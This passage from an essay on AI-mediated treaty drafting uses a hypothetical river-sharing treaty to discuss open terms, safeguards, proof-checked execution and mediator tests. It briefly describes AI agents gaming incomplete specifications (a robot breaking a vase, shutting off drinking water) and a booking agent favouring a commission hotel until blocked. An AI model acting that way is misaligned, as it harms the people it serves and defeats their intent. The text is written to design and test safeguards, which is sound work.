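| Collect each principal's reading | Asks for figures in concrete cases | Each principal corrects its record and decides what the mediator may share | Officials from one government give different figures |
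| Estimate the likelihood and cost of a dispute | Calculates values over a range of assumptions | Principals supply or correct the estimates | A small change in one estimate reverses the ranking |
| Choose a wording | Drafts several versions and tests them on cases | Principals choose | Readers disagree about a term that the parties meant to be explicit |
| Add safeguards | Looks for ways to obey the text and defeat its purpose | Principals approve the deciding body, its funding and the default rule | One side can block a decision by doing nothing |
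| Decide who or what may execute it | Separates terms that code can apply from terms that need judgement | Principals authorise each automatic action | A system acts on a word that nobody has turned into a figure |
| Set a review date | Keeps records and explains proposed amendments | Principals agree to any change | The date passes without a meeting |

Nobody has tested this procedure as a whole. Experiments support the parts in which an AI system finds gaps, interviews people privately or tries out a draft on concrete cases. The order of the steps, the choice of wording and the limits on automatic execution are proposals based on the theory and cases described earlier.

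Suppose three states, Upstream, Midstream and Downstream, are negotiating a ten-year treaty on a shared river. They have agreed on annual quotas of 100, 60 and 40 million cubic metres but have no drought clause. The chance of drought is 10 per cent each year.

### Listing the open terms

The list will never cover everything. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares contracts with reward functions, which specify how good each of an AI system's possible actions is. Reward functions are incomplete for much the same reasons as contracts, since designers cannot foresee every situation or measure everything they want. The paper concludes that designers should plan for incomplete specifications instead of treating each one as an accident.

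"Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment" gives the example of a robot that earns a reward for every box it carries across a room. If somebody puts a vase in its path, the robot knocks the vase over, because the reward function does not mention vases. A person hired on the same terms would walk around it, because law and custom add an unwritten term to the person's contract, which the person can usually predict.

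The same problem could arise with the river treaty. If the treaty requires Upstream to cut its withdrawals by 15 per cent, an AI agent might shut off a town's drinking water because that takes only one valve, whereas an official would start with the cotton fields. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that AI systems will need to learn how to read such outside norms, since no fixed list of values would be enough. For example, nobody would care about the vase if the boxes held medical equipment for badly injured patients.

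This only works for norms the parties share. All three states probably expect drinking water to come first, so a short sentence is enough. The states cannot rely on outside norms for the drought formula if Upstream believes long-standing use should decide each state's share and Downstream believes population should. The AI should therefore mark which gaps the parties would all fill the same way.

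The AI can also look for loopholes. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026), a proposal for binding AI agents to formal terms, suggests using an AI system to search for outcomes that satisfy every clause but that nobody wants. A travel contract might require a flight and a hotel without requiring the dates to match. In the river treaty, a limit on withdrawals "from the river" might allow a state to pump the same water from wells on the bank.

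### Finding out why each term is open

The AI next asks each state privately whether it overlooked the term, skipped it to save time or left it open because of a disagreement. A negotiator can mistake a minister's deliberate silence for an oversight, so the minister should confirm the answer.

If the reason for a gap remains unclear, the AI should treat the gap as deliberate. If there is a 30 per cent chance that it is deliberate, and pressing for a formula would end the talks in 40 per cent of such cases, then pressing would reduce the expected value of a treaty worth 100 by 12. A neutral note that "the draft does not mention groundwater" carries much less risk and still gives the states a chance to correct an oversight.

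### Collecting each state's reading

It is better to ask each state for figures than to ask what "equitably" means, because the broader question will probably produce three similar speeches about fairness. For example, if the states have to save 30 million cubic metres, how much should each cut? Equal volumes would mean 10 million each, while equal percentages would mean 15, 9 and 6 million. The AI can then change one fact at a time, such as whether Midstream has just filled a new reservoir, and ask again.

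To generate such cases, Dong and colleagues gave a language model two rival versions of a policy and asked for situations that would comply with one and violate the other. Simply asking a model to rate a policy can be badly misleading. When they constructed policies whose wording hid how much people would disagree about them, the models' direct ratings put the policies in nearly the reverse of the correct order.

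States also need to feel safe answering. In Yang and Nyarko's experiment, the private interviews took place after the two sides had agreed on a price. A buyer who needed the web domain for a product launch could then say so, because the seller could no longer use the deadline to raise the price. The states, however, have not yet settled the drought cut, so a state that reveals the largest cut it would accept gives away its bargaining position. The mediator should therefore ask how the state reads the word, not how much it would concede, and should follow the disclosure policy it announced at the start.

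States' readings can also change during the talks, so an AI mediator should ask each state for its reading again shortly before signing. Yang and Nyarko describe earlier software that tried to improve finished deals but did not let people revise the preferences they had stated before negotiating. In one study, only 21 of the 163 pairs of negotiators whose deals could have been better improved them.

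*Have your AI call my AI* (Godin, 2026) proposes that the two sides' AI systems write the contract together and append their interpretations to it. This would be a good way to expose an accidental mismatch between those interpretations. But if the states left a word like "equitably" vague on purpose, appending interpretations would write their disagreement into the treaty, so they should do this only for terms they intend to make explicit.

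### Estimating how likely a dispute is

Prediction markets offer some evidence on whether AI can foresee disputes from a text. A contract on such a market pays out if a named event happens, and its text defines what counts as that event. *What Prediction-Market Contracts Reveal at Launch* (2026) covers 529,408 contracts, of which 1,634 (0.31 per cent) led to a dispute.

Dong and colleagues cite a study by Hall and Paschal in which a language model scored contracts for clarity. In pairs where only one contract had led to a dispute, the scores ranked that contract as riskier about three times in four. The scores are useful for deciding which contracts a person should check first, but they would produce many false alarms. Disputes are so rare that if a screen flagged 70 per cent of the contracts that would lead to one and 30 per cent of the others, fewer than one flagged contract in a hundred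 would end in a dispute.

*Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (2026) reports a less encouraging test of four language models on contracts from Polymarket, a large prediction market. The contracts' wording gave only weak signals of a later dispute. Outside events, such as conflicting news reports and slow official confirmation, seemed to matter more.

Naming a source of facts may reduce disputes. In the larger study, 0.15 per cent of contracts that relied on a sports official led to disputes, compared with 1.01 per cent of contracts with no identifiable source. Some of this difference must arise because a football score is easier to establish than most events.

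Such data could also mislead an AI system. Contracts with language about unusual situations were riskier, probably because their drafters had foreseen trouble. Among those contracts, more complete language went with fewer disputes. A drafting tool that relied only on the first pattern might advise people to leave the language out.

The states should therefore base their estimate mainly on the weather. If the chance of a drought is 10 per cent each year, the chance of at least one in ten years is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent. A cautious first assumption is that a drought will cause a dispute if the states have not settled how to share the cuts. Officials, not the AI, should estimate what a dry season without an agreement would cost.

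### Choosing a kind of wording

The AI can then draft several versions of the clause. Most will use one or more of these forms:

| Form | When it fits | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | The parties can agree on a figure and measure the facts | The figure becomes wrong when conditions change |
| Standard, such as "equitably" | The right answer depends on later events, and the parties trust each other or a competent judge | Each side acts on its own reading first |
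| Contingency clause | A few foreseeable events matter, and the parties can verify them | Something else happens, or two clauses conflict |
| Recorded disagreement | The parties can admit their difference publicly, and nobody has to act on it soon | Opponents at home use it against the agreement |
| Delegation to a named body | The parties trust a procedure more than each other's figures | One side blocks appointments or withholds evidence |
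| Interim rule with a deadline | Somebody has to act before the parties can agree, and better information is coming | The side that benefits from the interim rule stalls |

Parties can combine these forms. For example, a treaty could record a disagreement about who owns the river and still contain a fixed rule for sharing water in July. A standard can also include guiding principles that the parties have worked through together.

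Making one duty explicit can weaken another that is harder to measure, as with the baseball players described earlier. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield cite the similar case of teachers, who would neglect creative problem-solving if they were paid by test scores. A strict limit on river withdrawals could lead farmers to drain the groundwater instead. Before replacing a vague duty with a number, the AI should ask what people might neglect in order to meet that number.

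### Three drafts of the drought clause

The first draft is a fixed table, written here as a sentence:

> If the average June flow at the border gauge is below 50 cubic metres per second, each State shall withdraw less than its quota over the next twelve months: 10 per cent less if the flow is at least 40, 20 per cent less if it is at least 30 but below 40, and 30 per cent less if it is below 30. If the border gauge fails, the States shall use the bridge gauge.

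The second uses a standard:

> In a drought the States shall reduce their withdrawals equitably. No automated system may change a State's withdrawals under this Article.

The third combines an interim rule with an expert panel:

> (1) If the average June flow at the border gauge is below 50 cubic metres per second, each State shall withdraw 10 per cent less than its quota from 1 July. This interim cut does not affect any State's view of what is equitable. (2) By 31 July the Drought Panel shall decide by majority on an equitable cut for each State, between 10 and 25 per cent of its quota, to last until the following 30 June. The interim cut applies until the Panel decides. (3) The States shall name the Panel's three members in Annex A when they sign. If the States do not fill a vacancy within 30 days, the remaining members shall fill it. (4) Automated systems may carry out the interim cut.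 They may carry out the Panel's cut once two members have signed the figures. A State may switch off its system but must then make the cut by other means. (5) The States shall try to agree on a permanent rule by the end of the third year. Until they agree, clauses 1 to 4 continue to apply.

The panel's range allows both readings of fairness. If the states have to save 30 million cubic metres, equal percentage cuts would mean 15 per cent for each state. Cuts of equal volume would mean 10 per cent for Upstream, about 17 per cent for Midstream and 25 per cent for Downstream. No state has to abandon its reading to sign, but each knows the largest cut it could face.

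### What the drafts are worth

The formula from the start of the discussion of open terms can compare these drafts:

value = (1 − f)(V − qD) − c

As before, f is the chance that the talks fail, q is the chance of a dispute, D is the cost of a dispute, c is the drafting cost, and V is 100. The value of q is 0 for the fixed table and 0.65 for the other two drafts.

| Draft | f | c | D | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
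| Fixed table | 0.4 | 5 | – | 55 |
| "Equitably" | 0 | 0 | 60 | 61 |
| Interim rule and panel | 0.15 | 3 | 20 | 71 |

The calculation for the last draft is 0.85 × (100 − 0.65 × 20) − 3, or about 71. The fixed table has a 40 per cent chance of failure even if each of the three states, deciding independently, would refuse it only about 16 per cent of the time.

These inputs are invented, and in real talks they would be rough guesses. The AI should therefore show how the result changes when one assumption changes:

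| Assumption | Fixed table | "Equitably" | Interim rule and panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original figures | 55 | 61 | 71 |
| A dispute over "equitably" costs 80 | 55 | 48 | 71 |
| Every drought causes a new dispute, not just the first | 55 | 40 | 65 |
| Half of all droughts cause no dispute | 55 | 76 | 75 |
| Talks over the panel fail 30 per cent of the time | 55 | 61 | 58 |

The open wording is worth less than the fixed table once a dispute costs more than about 69. The open wording works best if the states can settle many droughts informally, as Israel and Jordan did in 1999. If they expect to do this half the time, the panel is no longer worth having. The panel is also a poor choice if one government refuses on principle to let outsiders decide. With the original figures, the panel is worth choosing as long as its chance of ending the talks is below about 26 per cent.

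The third row shows why the states should ask what will happen after the first dispute. If they follow its outcome in later droughts, they need to count only the first dispute. If they start the argument again each time, the expected number of disputes in ten years is one, and the loss from the word "equitably" rises from 39 to 60.

### Adding safeguards

An explicit clause still depends on assumptions, such as that the gauge works and the panel has a budget. Ciliberto and colleagues suggest that parties list these before signing and record who is responsible for each, what evidence supports it and what will happen if it fails. For the river treaty, one entry might name the agency that maintains the gauge, require it to publish monthly calibration results and let the other states inspect the gauge.

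The list should also include people outside the agreement. Ciliberto and colleagues point out that parties can use enforceable commitments to harm others. The three states might share the remaining water perfectly and still leave none for fishing villages in the delta. An AI mediator can raise this, but governments have to decide what they owe those villages.

Other safeguards concern the AI agents themselves. In their survey *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) note that the ability to make binding commitments also makes threats more credible. Suppose Midstream's agent will automatically hold back water if Upstream takes too much, and Downstream's agent will respond by cutting off electricity exports to Midstream. A faulty gauge could start a conflict before any official has checked the reading.

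Hammond and colleagues suggest that regulators could require pauses when automated systems behave dangerously. They give the example of May 2010, when the American stock market lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes and a temporary halt in trading followed. The river treaty could require a pause after any suspected breach, so that officials can check the measurements before an agent responds.

### Deciding who or what may carry out the term

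An open term should not trigger automatic execution. Someone first has to turn it into a figure, and the parties should agree in advance on who will do this.

In the system that Ciliberto and colleagues propose, a program called the Airlock controls the tools an AI agent can use. Before each action, the agent has to supply a mathematical proof that the action will keep to the contract, and the Airlock runs the action only if the proof is valid. In their example, a family hires a travel agency's AI agent to book a three-night trip for up to €2,000, using only hotels rated at least 7 out of 10.

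Code cannot decide how good a hotel is, so when the parties sign, they name an "expert" whose verdict both must accept. The expert could be a specific AI model with a specific prompt. The agency's agent first tries to book a hotel that pays the agency a commission, but the Airlock blocks the booking because the hotel has no rating. The agent then asks the expert, which gives the hotel a 5. Asking again doesn't change the recorded score.

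A model's verdict may be good enough for a hotel, but it should not move the gates of a dam without human approval. A state might be able to sway the model by how it presents its evidence, just as a hotel might by how it writes its description. Ciliberto and colleagues suggest testing the model on borderline and misleading cases, fixing what evidence it receives and limiting repeated requests, but they have not evaluated whether these measures work. The choice of model also affects the outcome. Dong and colleagues cite a study in which different systems applying the same written principles agreed only 73 per cent of the time.

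Human approval can fail too. In 2003 an automated American missile defence system shot down a British plane and killed both people on board. Hammond and colleagues note that the operators had a minute to override the system but decided to trust it. A right to object within a short time is therefore a weak safeguard, and it is better if the agreement takes effect only when a person signs it.

That would be dangerous in a drought if the signature came late and nobody cut their withdrawals in the meantime. The interim cut solves this. It is explicit, so a program can apply it on 1 July, which gives the panel a month to consider the harder question. A state that distrusts the program can switch it off, but is still bound by its obligation.

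### Setting a review date

The river states should meet after the first drought or at the end of the third year, whichever comes first. There is a 73 per cent chance that the three years will pass without a drought. If they do, the states should rehearse one by asking the panel to decide, from the river's flow records, how it would have shared the cuts.

The original clause will influence these talks. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield draw on the economic theory of renegotiation, in which the first contract sets the terms on which the parties bargain over the next. The interim rule saves 20 million cubic metres by taking 10 million from Upstream, 6 million from Midstream and 4 million from Downstream. Equal cuts would take about 6.7 million from each, so Midstream and Downstream have a reason to keep the interim rule and delay a permanent one. The panel weakens that reason because it can set different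 shares in any drought.

An AI system can prepare for the review by recording flows, complaints and panel decisions. It can also explain what an amendment would change in practice. If a state proposes replacing "June flow" with "summer flow", for example, the system could list the past years in which the two wordings would have given different results.

Hammond and colleagues call for research on AI agents that can renegotiate commitments fairly and transparently when circumstances change. There is still little evidence on how well current agents would do this. Sajja and Zimmermann list renegotiation and arbitration as subjects for future work. Until there are better tests, agents should draft amendments and let their principals decide whether to adopt them.

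### Tests a developer could run

A developer can test the first steps by giving private instructions to states played by AIs. In one set of talks, all three states have forgotten about groundwater. In another, Upstream wants to leave it out because it plans to drill wells. The developer can check whether the mediator distinguishes the two cases, including when Upstream lies about its reason. The developer should penalize the mediator more for ending good talks by pressing the states to fill a deliberate gap than for adding an unnecessary note.

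Another test checks whether the mediator leaks secrets. The developer runs the same talks many times, changing only Downstream's confidential reading (equal volumes or equal percentages), and asks a separate model to guess the reading from the messages Upstream receives. If the mediator reveals nothing, the guesses should be right about half the time. In a test of 100 runs, chance alone would produce 65 or more correct guesses only about 0.2% of the time.

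People from each state should test the wording by applying every draft to the same cases. Dong and colleagues typically used 30 simulated raters and 50 to 60 cases, and found that rankings became fairly stable with fewer. Their scores are only comparable between texts tested with the same cases and raters, so a developer cannot set one passing score for all treaties.

Execution is easier to test. The developer gives the system agreements in which an automatic action depends on words such as "equitably", and urgent messages from one side asking it to act. The system fails if it acts before the named body has supplied a figure. The tests should also include explicit clauses, because otherwise a system that refuses everything would get a perfect score.

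The most demanding test would simulate the whole ten years. ContractSim, the test suite behind the catering game, is a good starting point because it covers both negotiation and performance. The developer would need to add a third party, a way for the parties to talk after signing, and a panel. Each draft should be tested under the same simulated weather, because about 35 per cent of simulated decades will have no drought. Failed talks should count as zero, since leaving them out would overstate the fixed table's performance.

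The simulation should also check that each state could actually do what its agent offers. In ContractSim, only 69 to 89 per cent of the caterer's proposals were feasible, depending on which model played the role. Sajja and Zimmermann also rewrote the catering game as a hotel-cleaning contract and an AI-hosting contract with equivalent numbers, and the agents behaved similarly. A developer could likewise replace the river with a shared power grid and keep the numbers equivalent. If the agents honour the panel's decisions in only one version, the developer should not trust them in either.
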